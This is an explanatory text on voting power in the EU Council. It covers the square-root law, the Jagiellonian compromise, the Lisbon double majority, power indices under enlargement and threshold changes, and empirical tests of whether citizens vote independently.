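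Penrose wrote in 1952 that requiring two votes on every decision, one by population and one by country, would favour large countries. Życzkowski and Słomczyński found that this double test also favours very small countries, for which the vote by country matters most, at the expense of medium-sized ones. Governments nevertheless kept it in the final text of the Constitution, which they signed in October 2004, with thresholds of 55 per cent of countries and 65 per cent of the population.

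Before the Nice conference in 2000, Sweden proposed weights roughly proportional to the square roots of the populations. Machover says that the Swedes wanted a convenient way to keep giving larger countries more votes, but fewer per inhabitant, and did not really intend to implement Penrose's law. Their threshold of 71.57 per cent was also too high for power to follow weight closely. The proposal attracted little support.

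French and Dutch voters rejected the Constitution in 2005. When governments negotiated a replacement in 2007, Poland demanded the Jagiellonian Compromise in place of the double test. The campaign drew newspaper attention to the square root, some of it critical. VoxEU's *Poland's square root ness* quotes the Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman, who wrote that the demand combined "obscurity, absurdity and vehemence". VoxEU replied that the square root is "almost sacred" to people who know the game theory of voting.

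According to Machover, Poland argued its case very insistently at the Brussels summit in June 2007 but was almost alone. Its isolation is surprising if one looks only at shares of power. Słomczyński and Życzkowski had compared the Constitution's rule with square-root weights and a threshold of 61.4 per cent for the 27 member countries of 2007. The table gives some of the normalised Banzhaf indices.

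| | Germany | France | Poland | Netherlands | Greece | Latvia | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution's rule | 11.87% | 8.74% | 5.89% | 3.51% | 2.88% | 1.82% | 1.58% |
| Square-root rule | 9.54% | 8.12% | 6.50% | 4.22% | 3.49% | 1.61% | 0.66% |

The square-root rule would have given larger shares to 16 of the 27 countries, from Spain down to Ireland. Countries with around 11 million people, such as Greece, Portugal and Belgium, would have gained more in relative terms than Poland. But Germany would have lost over two percentage points, and Malta would have lost more than half its share.

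Governments had several reasons to refuse. All of them, including Poland, had signed the Constitution's rule less than three years earlier, and changing it would have reopened a hard-won bargain. The double test also rested on two familiar principles, equality of states and equality of citizens. Machover adds that governments generally care more about blocking proposals than passing them, and that the four largest countries insisted on being able to block a proposal together. Those four had about a third of the square-root votes, so giving them a joint veto would have required a threshold of about 67 per cent, well above the critical threshold.

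Some politicians also held that no decision should pass without the support of most member states. The 25-member version of the compromise did not guarantee this, since the nine largest countries together could reach the 62 per cent threshold. Życzkowski and Słomczyński replied that those nine had 82.7 per cent of the population and that 97.5 per cent of the winning coalitions included at least 13 countries. They also offered a variant that added a majority of countries as a second requirement, set the threshold at 66 per cent, and made weights proportional to population raised to the power 0.53 instead of 0.5. This would have met the objection but given up the single simple criterion that was one of the proposal's main attractions.

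The summit kept the double test, which became part of the Lisbon Treaty. Poland obtained a delay, so the new rule did not apply until November 2014, and until March 2017 any country could ask for a vote under the Nice rules instead. Machover considers the Lisbon rule much further from the square-root law than the Nice rule.

Four months after the summit, Machover told a workshop in Warsaw that supporters should stop presenting the weights and the threshold as a single package. He argued that most people know what a square root is, but that the justification for 61.6 per cent is hard to understand for anyone who has not studied voting power. He and Leech had calculated, for each threshold from 51 per cent upwards, which weights would make the power of 27 countries proportional to the square roots of their populations. These weights hardly change until the threshold reaches about 70 per cent,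 so a council could use plain square-root weights with any threshold between 55 and 69 per cent and still give all citizens nearly equal power. Governments could then negotiate the threshold on other grounds, such as how easily the council should be able to act.

That advice would have helped with the demand for a blocking minority, since 67 per cent lies within this range. It probably would not have saved the proposal in 2007, because the square-root rule's biggest change was to Germany's share of power, which depended mainly on the weights.

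## How is power shared out in the EU Council now?

The double test of countries and population, which governments kept in 2007 despite Poland's objections, is now the Council's main voting rule. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, ministers use it to adopt about 80 per cent of EU legislation. A proposal from the European Commission has a *qualified majority* if

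- at least 55 per cent of member states vote for it, which currently means 15 out of 27, and
- those states have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The one exception is that a *blocking minority* must include at least four states, so a proposal with three or fewer opponents passes even if its supporters have less than 65 per cent of the population. Without this clause, Germany, France and Italy could together block any proposal, because they have 47 per cent of the EU's population.

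An abstention counts as a vote against, so ministers who take part have only two real options, as the Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes. A proposal that does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief needs 20 states instead of 15, but the population test stays the same. If some countries do not take part, for example because they have opted out of the policy, the percentages apply only to those that do.

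The Council updates the population figures every year. For 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the EU's population at 452,162,974, so the member states supporting a proposal must together have at least 293,905,933 inhabitants. Germany has 18.47 per cent of the total and Malta 0.13 per cent.

### From fixed weights to populations

From 1958 to 2014 each country had a fixed number of votes, which governments had to renegotiate or extend at every enlargement. According to CVCE's table of these weights, the system changed little at first. From 1973 until 2004, France, Germany and Italy had ten votes each, Luxembourg had two, and the threshold was always about 71 per cent of the total.

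The Nice Treaty's weights, which applied from November 2004, ranged from 3 votes for Malta to 29 for the largest countries. By 2007 a Commission proposal needed 255 of the 345 votes, or 73.9 per cent, from a majority of the member states. Any country could also ask for a check that the supporters represented at least 62 per cent of the population. The Lisbon Treaty dropped the negotiated weights and kept the other two tests with higher thresholds, so the rule now adjusts automatically when populations change or a country joins.

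The present rule also makes proposals much easier to pass. The power to act was 3.6 per cent under the Nice rules for 25 members. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, put it at 13.2 per cent for the present rule.

The Ioannina compromise of the 1990s let countries just short of a blocking minority ask the Council to keep looking for a solution. A version of it survives alongside the formal vote, for opponents who have 55 per cent of the population needed to block a proposal, or 55 per cent of the number of states needed. They can delay a decision but cannot turn a winning coalition into a losing one, so calculations of voting power leave the compromise out.

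### Three weighted rules in one

Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, describe the qualified majority as a combination of three weighted voting rules. Adapted to 27 members, they are:

- *Population:* each country's weight is its population, and the threshold is 65 per cent of the total.
- *States:* each country has one vote, and the threshold is 15.
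- *Four-state clause:* each country has one vote, and the threshold is 24.

A coalition wins if it passes both the population and states tests, or if it has at least 24 members. No single list of weights can reproduce this rule. Four coalitions show why, here with the official populations for 2026.

| Coalition | States | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 largest countries | 14 | 90.4% | Loses |
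| Everyone except Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium | 23 | 59.7% | Loses |
| The 14 largest, with Malta and Luxembourg in place of France | 15 | 75.5% | Wins |
| The 23 countries, with France in place of Malta and Luxembourg | 22 | 74.6% | Wins |

When the two losing coalitions swap France for Malta and Luxembourg, both become winning. If a single list of weights existed, each losing coalition would weigh less than the threshold, so together they would weigh less than twice the threshold. Each winning coalition would weigh at least the threshold, so together they would weigh at least twice the threshold. But the swap only moves members from one coalition to the other, so the combined weight cannot change. Game theorists call such an exchange a *trade*, and one trade is enough to rule out a single list.

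The *dimension* of a voting rule is the smallest number of weighted rules that can reproduce it when a coalition must satisfy all of them at once. Without the four-state clause, the Council's dimension would be two, but the clause lets some coalitions win without passing the population test, which is hard to express as a set of requirements that must all hold. Kurz and Napel proved that the dimension was at least seven for the 28 members of the time. The highest they knew of for any other rule used by a real institution was three, for the Council's own rule under the Nice Treaty. Ley and Merkert (2026), in *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule*, found that it was exactly eight with 2014 populations. For an EU without the United Kingdom, Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, could only place it between 8 and 1,362.

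The clause complicates the mathematics but can be left out here, because it has almost no effect on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. It matters only if exactly three countries oppose a proposal and have more than 35 per cent of the population between them. Kovács and colleagues cite a count of 19 such cases, and Petróczy and Csató report 21 or 22, depending on the year of the population data. The figures for 2026 give 20, out of about 134 million possible coalitions. Thirteen of the 20 consist of Germany, France and one other country, which can be as small as Bulgaria.

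The clause matters more on measures that give more weight to large coalitions. For the 28-member Council, Kurz and Napel added up the changes that the clause made to all countries' shares of power. The total was less than 0.0001 percentage points on the normalised Banzhaf index, 0.5 points on the Shapley-Shubik index and 16.7 points on the nucleolus. If members usually agreed, proposals would also face only three opponents far more often than if each country voted by coin toss.

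### Large, middle-sized and small countries

Kovács and colleagues calculated both indices for all 27 members from 2023 population data. The table gives about half of their figures. The last column is calculated from these figures by dividing each country's normalised Banzhaf index by the square root of its population share.

| Country | Population (%) | Normalised Banzhaf (%) | Shapley-Shubik (%) | Banzhaf ÷ √population |
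|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81 | 12.21 | 18.14 | 2.8 |
| France | 15.18 | 10.08 | 13.60 | 2.6 |
| Italy | 13.12 | 8.77 | 11.48 | 2.4 |
| Spain | 10.72 | 7.69 | 9.27 | 2.3 |
| Poland | 8.20 | 6.21 | 6.64 | 2.2 |
| Romania | 4.25 | 3.94 | 3.81 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 3.97 | 3.79 | 3.60 | 1.9 |
| Belgium | 2.62 | 3.08 | 2.62 | 1.9 |
| Austria | 2.03 | 2.76 | 2.21 | 1.9 |
| Ireland | 1.16 | 2.30 | 1.59 | 2.1 |
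| Croatia | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.37 | 2.3 |
| Slovenia | 0.47 | 1.93 | 1.08 | 2.8 |
| Luxembourg | 0.15 | 1.75 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| Malta | 0.12 | 1.74 | 0.83 | 5.0 |

Both indices rank the countries in order of population, but the gap between large and small countries is narrower on the normalised Banzhaf index. The five largest countries have 66 per cent of the EU's people, 59 per cent of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index and 45 per cent on the normalised Banzhaf index. The eight smallest, from Croatia down to Malta, have 3 per cent of the people, 8 per cent of Shapley-Shubik power and 15 per cent of Banzhaf power.

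Petróczy and Csató prefer the Shapley-Shubik index for the Council because they think governments' preferences are similar rather than independent. This is Straffin's homogeneity assumption, and it is more realistic than treating each vote as an independent coin toss. The disagreement described earlier is about whether the assumption belongs in a measure of the voting rule itself.

### Who has the least power?

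Under the square-root law, a citizen's indirect power is proportional to their country's power in the Council divided by the square root of its population. The last column therefore compares the indirect power of citizens of different countries. If the Council's rule gave all citizens equal indirect power, every country would score 2.3.

Citizens of middle-sized countries do worst. Compared with a Dutch or Belgian citizen, a German has about one and a half times the indirect power and a Maltese more than two and a half times. The 15 countries from Poland down to Ireland by population, home to 39 per cent of the EU's people, all score below 2.3. Slovenia, with two million inhabitants, gets the same score as Germany.

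The two criteria together produce this pattern. In *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*, Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues (2018) sort the coalitions in which a country is pivotal by whether it is pivotal on the states criterion, the population criterion or both.

A country is pivotal on the states criterion if exactly 14 others vote yes and the population test is met. This is nearly as likely for Malta as for a much larger country. If the other 26 members each vote yes or no with equal probability, exactly 14 vote yes about 14 per cent of the time, and in roughly a fifth of those cases the 14 have at least 65 per cent of the population. Malta's Penrose-Banzhaf measure is therefore about 3 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the states criterion.

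A country is pivotal on the population criterion if enough states vote yes and, without it, their share of the EU's population falls short of 65 per cent by no more than the country's own share. That range of shortfalls is as wide as the country's share, so this part of its power grows roughly in proportion to its population.

A country's power thus consists of a fixed amount, which is the same for everyone, and an amount proportional to its population. With p for the population share in per cent, the formula

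> normalised Banzhaf index ≈ 1.65 + 0.555 × p

reproduces all 27 values to within 0.2 percentage points. Dividing by the square root of p gives 1.65/√p + 0.555 × √p. The fixed amount dominates in very small countries and the proportional amount in very large ones. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at a population share of 1.65 ÷ 0.555, or about 3 per cent. This lies between Belgium and the Netherlands.

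The Council's formula combines equal power with power proportional to population, which gives a straight line, while the square-root curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out. The line can cross the curve twice, near Croatia and near Spain, but it lies below the curve in between, so the opposite biases of the two parts do not cancel out for mid-sized countries.

The result depends on the standard of fairness. Petróczy and Csató compare each country's Shapley-Shubik index with its population share, a choice based on how far people in the same country agree. By that test, 20 countries, with only a quarter of the EU's people, have more power than their population justifies. Poland does worst, with an index in the table above that is 81 per cent of its population share, against 96 per cent for Germany.

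### When countries vote as a bloc

Governments often coordinate their positions, and Kovács and colleagues calculated the power of several groups as if each always voted the same way. The table compares each group's power with the sum of its members' shares when they vote separately.

| Bloc | Population (%) | Normalised Banzhaf: separate | Normalised Banzhaf: bloc | Shapley-Shubik: separate | Shapley-Shubik: bloc |
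|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 33.99 | 22.29 | 18.35 | 31.74 | 41.09 |
| France, Germany and Poland | 42.19 | 28.50 | 21.74 | 38.38 | 49.60 |
| Visegrád group (Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia) | 13.96 | 14.33 | 14.93 | 13.02 | 14.36 |
| Nordic-Baltic group (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Sweden) | 6.27 | 13.42 | 14.95 | 9.00 | 10.72 |

If France and Germany formed a bloc, they would keep the same absolute power, because the Penrose-Banzhaf measure of a two-member bloc is exactly the sum of its members' measures. Their share of the total, given by the normalised Banzhaf index, would still fall by nearly a fifth, from 22.29 to 18.35 per cent, because the other countries would gain power. For the share to fall that far, the total must grow by 21 per cent, so the other 25 countries must gain 28 per cent on average.

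The other 25 countries gain when France and Germany vote as a bloc, because proposals rarely pass without both. If only one of the two votes yes, the others have to supply between 46 and 50 of their 66 percentage points of population, which happens less than a tenth of the time. If both vote yes, 31 points are enough. When every vote is random, France and Germany both vote yes a quarter of the time if they vote separately and half the time if they vote as a bloc. The bloc therefore doubles how often both vote yes, which is when the other members' votes matter most. On a bell-curve estimate, the Council's power to act rises from 13 to about 19 per cent.

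The alliance would still change the two partners' influence. If they support a proposal only when both governments favour it, each has half of the bloc's power. By the same estimate, Germany's influence would fall from about 21 to 19 per cent, and France's would rise from about 18 to 19. France's small gain would equal Germany's loss.

The Shapley-Shubik index, by contrast, jumps from 31.74 to 41.09 per cent. France and Germany together are only about one percentage point short of the 35 per cent of the population needed to block a proposal. When many countries are in favour, the states criterion is easily met and only the population test remains, so the bloc decides the outcome. The Shapley-Shubik index gives these large coalitions much more weight.

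This also explains why the two indices disagree about the Visegrád group. If its four members vote as a bloc, the group is the most powerful player in the Council on the normalised Banzhaf index, but Germany is ahead of it on the Shapley-Shubik index. The group has four states but only 14 per cent of the population, while Germany is one state with almost 19 per cent. The group's four votes matter most when the number of supporting states is close to 15, which is common if every state votes by coin toss. Germany's population matters most when nearly all the other states are in favour.

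Such a reversal cannot happen between individual countries, because each counts as one state and the more populous of any two can do everything the other can in a vote. A bloc, however, can have more states but fewer people than a country or another bloc, so their ranking can depend on the index. The Nordic-Baltic group is the more extreme case, with six states but only a third of Germany's population. It ranks first on the normalised Banzhaf index and fourth on the Shapley-Shubik index.

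### Unanimity

The Council must be unanimous on matters that governments consider sensitive, such as taxation and the admission of new members. Under Article 238 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision, so only a vote against is a veto. When the Council decides by qualified majority, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

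Under unanimity, if one ignores abstentions, a country is pivotal only when all 26 others vote yes, which is one of 2^26 (about 67 million) possible combinations of their votes. Every country has the same probability of being pivotal, so each has 1/27 of the normalised power, or 3.7 per cent. Moving from qualified majority to unanimity would double Malta's normalised power, but its probability of being pivotal would fall from about 3 per cent to almost nothing. Every other country's probability would also fall to almost nothing.

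Kovács and colleagues remark that unanimity is the main protection for the interests of middle-sized countries. Coleman's two measures, the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it, separate what such a country gains from what it loses. Under unanimity, each country's power to prevent action is 1, compared with about 0.8 for Germany and 0.11 for Malta under a qualified majority. But each country's power to initiate action under unanimity is less than one in a hundred million, because its vote could turn only one of the 134 million losing coalitions into a winning one. A government that mostly wants to keep things as they are can reasonably prefer unanimity, while one that wants the Council to adopt new laws has good reason to accept the risk of being outvoted.

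## What happens when countries join or leave the EU, or the thresholds move?

If a country joins or leaves the Council, the power of every other member changes, sometimes in the opposite direction from its share of the votes. Members' power can also change if governments change the 55 and 65 per cent thresholds.

### The paradox of new members

When a voting body admits a new member, some existing members can gain power even though their share of the votes falls. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso showed this in their 1976 article and named it the *paradox of new members*. For example, take the earlier council, where one member has one vote and the rest have two. If it grows from four members to five, the small member goes from having no power to having as much as everyone else.

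The classic real case is Luxembourg, which gained voting power when Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973. The four largest countries then had ten votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands five, Denmark and Ireland three, and Luxembourg two, with a threshold of 41. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast 39 or 40 votes in favour. No combination gives 39, but five give 40: the four large countries alone, or any three of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg's Penrose-Banzhaf measure was therefore 5/256, or about 2 per cent, up from zero before the enlargement.

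Governments also rewrote the weights in 1973, so this is not a pure case of the paradox. When Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, the old members kept theirs and the threshold rose to 45 out of 63. Luxembourg's measure rose again, to 26/512, or about 5 per cent, which equalled that of Denmark and Ireland, with three votes each. According to Kovács and colleagues, Brams and Affuso found in 1985 that Luxembourg had gained with every enlargement.

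### A matter of rounding

The present rule has no negotiated weights, but the number of states that must support a proposal has to be a whole number. The table shows how many states are needed to meet the 55 per cent threshold in Councils of different sizes. The last column gives the chance of reaching that number if every state votes by coin toss.

| Members | 55 per cent of members | States required | Chance that enough states vote yes |
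|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 14.30 | 15 | 28% |
| 27 | 14.85 | 15 | 35% |
| 28 | 15.40 | 16 | 29% |
| 33 | 18.15 | 19 | 24% |
| 35 | 19.25 | 20 | 25% |
| 36 | 19.80 | 20 | 31% |

A country's power has two parts, a fixed amount from the states criterion and an amount proportional to its population. Kirsch and colleagues used a normal approximation to study how these parts change. It treats the number of states voting yes and their combined population as two correlated bell curves. If the states criterion becomes harder to meet, more proposals with enough population behind them fail for lack of states. The fixed amount then makes up more of the total, so small countries' share of power grows and large countries' share shrinks. If the criterion becomes easier to meet, the reverse happens.

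When the United Kingdom left in 2020, the number of states required fell from 16 out of 28 to 15 out of 27, which made the states criterion easier to meet. The EU also lost about 13 per cent of its population, so every remaining country's population share rose by the same factor, and the largest countries gained the most percentage points. Both changes favoured large countries. Under the normal approximation, Germany's normalised Banzhaf index rose from about 10.3 to 12.2 per cent, while Malta's fell slightly. Kovács and colleagues cite half a dozen studies that found Brexit mainly helped large countries. Kleinowski reached a similar result with a model that does not treat all coalitions as equally likely. Petróczy and Csató report that he found the seven most populous countries can now form a blocking coalition much more easily.

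If another country left, a qualified majority would still need 15 states, but out of 26 members. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy showed in 2022 that this would make the states criterion harder to meet and shift power back towards small countries. One more exit would cut the requirement to 14 out of 25 and favour large countries again.

Kirsch and colleagues concluded that such reversals are usually inherent in a double majority, but that the EU's population distribution makes them much stronger. If all countries had the same population, the two criteria would measure the same thing, and all members would have equal power whatever the thresholds. In the EU, five countries have two thirds of the people, so a proposal can easily meet one criterion and fail the other.

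### Six or nine new members

Montenegro is closest to joining. It has about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population, so it would barely affect the population criterion, but the number of states required would rise from 15 to 16. Kirsch calculated in 2022 that its accession would give small countries more power and large ones less. By the normal approximation, Germany's normalised index would drop from 12.2 to about 11 per cent and Malta's would rise from 1.7 to about 1.9. Malta's absolute power, its chance of being pivotal, would also rise by nearly a tenth.

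Kovács and colleagues studied larger expansions of the EU. In their first scenario, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kosovo, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia join together. The EU's population grows by 3.9 per cent, while the number of states needed for a qualified majority rises from 15 to 19. The six newcomers have less than 4 per cent of the population but 12 per cent of the normalised Banzhaf power.

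The large countries would bear most of the loss, and the smallest would gain a little. Montenegro would have 1.80 per cent of the power. Malta, with slightly fewer people, would have almost the same, up from 1.74 per cent now. Latvia would gain 0.02 percentage points and Slovenia 0.01. (Kovács and colleagues write 2 points and 1 point, but their own figures for countries of similar size show that this is a slip.) Lithuania, which is slightly larger than Slovenia, would lose power. On the Shapley-Shubik index, Latvia and Slovenia would neither gain nor lose.

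These gains are in shares of total voting power, and the total would shrink. On the normal approximation, the power to act would fall from 13 to about 10 per cent, and Malta's chance of being pivotal would stay just under 3 per cent. Malta would gain relative to other members but have no more influence on the outcome. In 1973 and 1981, by contrast, Luxembourg's own chance of being pivotal rose.

In the second scenario, Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia join the enlarged Union. The population is then 14.5 per cent larger than today, and a proposal needs the support of 20 of the 36 states. The table compares the largest countries' shares of power with their present shares.

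| Country | Normalised Banzhaf: 27 members | Normalised Banzhaf: 36 members | Shapley-Shubik: 27 members | Shapley-Shubik: 36 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 12.21% | 10.08% | 18.14% | 15.62% |
| France | 10.08% | 8.29% | 13.60% | 11.82% |
| Italy | 8.77% | 7.19% | 11.48% | 9.98% |
| Spain | 7.69% | 6.14% | 9.27% | 8.01% |
| Ukraine | – | 5.40% | – | 6.78% |
| Poland | 6.21% | 4.91% | 6.64% | 6.10% |

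Every present member loses voting power, including the smallest, and Ukraine ranks fifth. Kovács and colleagues doubt that many governments would support such an enlargement under the current voting rule. Part of the loss is arithmetic, since shares must add up to 100 per cent and the nine newcomers would have 18.6 per cent between them. Governments may also care more about other effects of enlargement than about losing a fifth of their voting power.

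By the normalised Banzhaf index, large countries would lose less power in a Union of 36 members than in one of 33. If France and Germany voted as a bloc, its index would fall from 18.35 per cent to 13.98 with 33 members, but only to 14.59 with 36. Rounding explains much of the difference, since passing a proposal would take 19 states out of 33 but 20 out of 36, a smaller proportion. The bloc's Shapley-Shubik index would instead fall further with 36 members, from 41.09 per cent now to 33.28, compared with 37.00 with 33. The bloc can now almost block a proposal alone, but in a Union of 36 it would have less than 30 per cent of the population.

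The order of accession could also matter. All six Western Balkan countries would lose power if the other three joined after them. Serbia's share, for example, would drop from 2.36 to 2.04 per cent. Once they were members, each of the six could veto the next enlargement.

The study combines population figures from different years: 2023 for the present members, Moldova and Georgia, 2021 for the Western Balkans, and 2022 for Ukraine. Ukraine's figure of nearly 41 million is the most doubtful, because of the war, migration and the lack of a recent census. It places Ukraine fifth, ahead of Poland, which has just under 37 million people. If Ukraine had fewer people than Poland, it would rank sixth. The finding that everybody loses does not depend on Ukraine's figure.

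Which countries join matters more. Without Georgia, which would have less than 1 per cent of the enlarged Union's population, there would be 35 members and a proposal would still need 20 states. The states criterion would then be almost as hard to meet as with 33 members. Malta would avoid much of its loss, since the normal approximation gives it about 1.6 per cent of the power, compared with 1.4 per cent in a Union of 36.

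### Moving the thresholds

Governments could also change the thresholds. Petróczy and Csató calculated every country's Shapley-Shubik index for population thresholds from 51 to 80 per cent and for requirements of 11 to 20 states. They stopped at 80 per cent because above that Germany, with 18.59 per cent of the population in their data, would be close to having a veto alone.

Germany nearly always gains power from a higher population threshold and a lower states threshold, and Malta from the opposite. Romania and the Netherlands, with about 4 per cent of the population each, keep almost the same power whatever the thresholds are. This is because power rises with population in a straight line, and changing the thresholds tilts that line around the point for a country of average population. Such a country, with 3.7 per cent of the population, always has 1/27 of the power because all shares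 must add up to 100 per cent.

The line is only an approximation, and Poland departs from it. With 15 states required, raising the population threshold first increases Poland's power, then leaves it unchanged, then increases it again and finally reduces it. Petróczy and Csató suspect this is because Poland is hard to replace in a coalition. No other country is close to it in size, whereas a small country usually has several others of similar size.

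The thresholds also determine how easily the Council can act. The table lists the present rule and the five alternatives that would cause the smallest losses of Shapley-Shubik power.

| Population threshold | States required | Power to act | Largest relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (now) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 1.98% |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.54% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.19% |
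| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.20% |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | Romania, 3.21% |

If governments lowered both thresholds together, the Council could therefore pass proposals much more easily while each country's share of power stayed nearly the same. In September 2023, a Franco-German working group instead recommended 60 per cent for both criteria, which would require 17 of the 27 states. Petróczy and Csató found that this would reduce the power to act to 8.4 per cent and shift power strongly towards small countries, effects the working group had not examined.

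Any rule that makes proposals easier to pass would reduce the power of either most countries or the countries with most of the population. That makes reform harder, because the thresholds are in the Treaty on European Union and every member state must agree to amend it.

The finding that shares would hardly move also depends on the index used. By the normal approximation, the rule with 61 per cent and 14 states would raise Germany's Penrose-Banzhaf measure from about 21 to about 31 per cent, and Malta's only from about 2.8 to 3.1 per cent. Both states would be pivotal more often, but Malta's normalised Banzhaf index would fall by more than a tenth, while its Shapley-Shubik index would change little.

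### The proposals of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission published a plan called "Preparing for a Larger Union". It would keep the 55 and 65 per cent thresholds but replace unanimity with qualified majority voting in more areas. According to Albanian Daily News' *EU Roadmap for a Larger Union, Proposing Major Changes to Decision-Making* (2026), these include sanctions, foreign and security policy, human rights and measures against tax fraud. A qualified majority would also be enough for intermediate steps in accession talks, but admitting a new member would still require unanimity.

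The Commission wants to use *passerelle clauses*, treaty provisions that let governments move a policy area to majority voting without rewriting the treaty. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission had earlier observed that only a unanimous decision can trigger the general clause, so any government can block its use. Diplomats quoted in Euronews' *EU Commission throws down the gauntlet to member states* (2026) thought governments were unlikely to agree.

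The heads of state or government discussed the plan in the European Council on 15 October. They "took note" of it and called for internal reforms before enlargement, but decided nothing about voting rules (Europa Press, *Los líderes europeos defienden reformar la UE para prepararla a su ampliación*, 2026). The European Parliament has gone further than the Commission and asked for a new definition of the qualified majority to improve the balance between larger and other states.

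The Penrose-Banzhaf measure can show the formal effects of moving from unanimity to qualified majority voting. In a Union of 36, ignoring abstentions, a proposal would pass in only one of about 69 billion combinations of votes under unanimity, compared with roughly one in nine under a qualified majority. Every country would be pivotal far more often under a qualified majority, and large countries would gain the most.

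The measure cannot show how often real decisions on sanctions would pass, because it assumes that governments vote at random, which they do not. Majority voting helps most when only one or two governments oppose the rest. Groups that include larger countries could still block decisions, as the Centre for European Reform points out.

The plan also mentions an "emergency brake" to protect essential national interests. Calculations based on the voting thresholds leave out both this brake and the Ioannina compromise. If a single government could stop any vote by invoking the brake, the Council would in effect require unanimity again. The amount of power the reform would transfer therefore depends on the conditions for using the brake and how readily governments use it.

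Another proposal would let the EU suspend a new member's vote in the Council during its first 15 years if the country seriously breached EU values. If the percentage thresholds then applied only to the remaining states, as they already do when a country does not take part in a policy, the suspension would affect the other countries' power in the same way as an exit. In a Council of 28, suspending Montenegro's vote would lower the number of states required from 16 to 15, and Germany would regain the share of power it lost when Montenegro joined.

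## Do citizens vote independently, as the square-root law assumes?

The square-root law implies that Belgian and Dutch citizens have the least influence in the EU Council. This result depends on the random voting model, in which citizens vote by coin toss. One can defend the model as a neutral way to judge a voting rule for council members, but when applied to millions of citizens it also predicts how close elections will be, which can be checked against actual results.

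### What coin tossing predicts

If n citizens vote by tossing coins, the difference between the two sides, as a proportion of all votes, follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For a million voters this is 0.1 percentage points, but Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) note in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that large elections typically end with much wider margins. A result of 53 to 47 per cent would be 60 standard deviations from a tie.

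The model also predicts that large elections are closer than small ones, and the square-root law depends on this second prediction. One vote is 1/n of the total, so it can decide the result only if the yes share falls within a strip of about that width around one half. Therefore

> chance of deciding ≈ f(½) ÷ n

where f(½) is the height, at 50 per cent, of the probability curve for the yes share. Under random voting the curve becomes narrower and taller as n grows, with f(½) = √(2n/π). Dividing by n gives √(2 ÷ (πn)), Penrose's result. If the height did not depend on the size of the electorate, the chance of deciding would fall as 1/n instead.

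### When nobody knows which way the country leans

Good and Mayer (1975) and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) derived this 1/n rule. Suppose each citizen votes yes with probability p, and p is uncertain because nobody knows in advance how popular the proposal will be. In a large electorate, the share of yes votes will be almost exactly p. The probability density of that share at 50 per cent is then the density of p at one half, which does not depend on the number of voters.

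The simplest case is Straffin's homogeneity assumption applied to citizens, where all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The density is then 1, and a citizen's chance of deciding is exactly 1/n when n is odd. Each citizen's Shapley-Shubik index is also 1/n.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, consider an election with 10,000 voters in which a forecast gives one party 52 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. The height of the curve at 50 per cent is

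> 1 ÷ (0.03 × √(2π)) × exp(−½ × (0.02 ÷ 0.03)²) = 13.3 × 0.80 = 10.6

A voter's chance of deciding the outcome is 10.6/n, or about 0.1 per cent. (The article gives 1.84/n, which does not follow from these inputs.) Under random voting, the chance would be 0.8 per cent. The table applies the same forecast to larger electorates.

| Voters | Chance under random voting | Chance with a forecast of 52 ± 3 per cent |
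|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 9.4 million |

If the forecast error stays at 3 points, a hundredfold increase in the electorate makes a voter a hundred times less likely to be decisive, rather than ten times as the square-root law predicts.

A citizen's chance of deciding the vote depends heavily on the uncertainty about p. If each of the 10,000 citizens were known to vote yes with probability exactly 0.52, independently of the others, that chance would be only about 1 in 375,000. With a million such citizens it would be practically zero. For independent voters who share a known p, the square-root law therefore holds only when p is one half, or so close to it that the difference is negligible compared with the random variation in the vote.

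### Margins in real elections

Gelman and colleagues tested whether margins shrink as electorates grow. They plotted the margin against the number of voters, n, for every US state in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, and found the power of n that fitted best. The exponent would be −0.5 if citizens voted at random and 0 if margins did not depend on the number of voters. The best fit was −0.16.

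California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. Its typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's with an exponent of −0.5, but more than half of Vermont's with an exponent of −0.16.

They repeated the exercise for five other groups of elections:

- lower houses of US state legislatures, 1984 to 1990
- US state senates, 1984 to 1990
- the US House of Representatives, 1896 to 1992
- the US Senate, 1988 to 1996
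- national elections in Europe, 1950 to 1998

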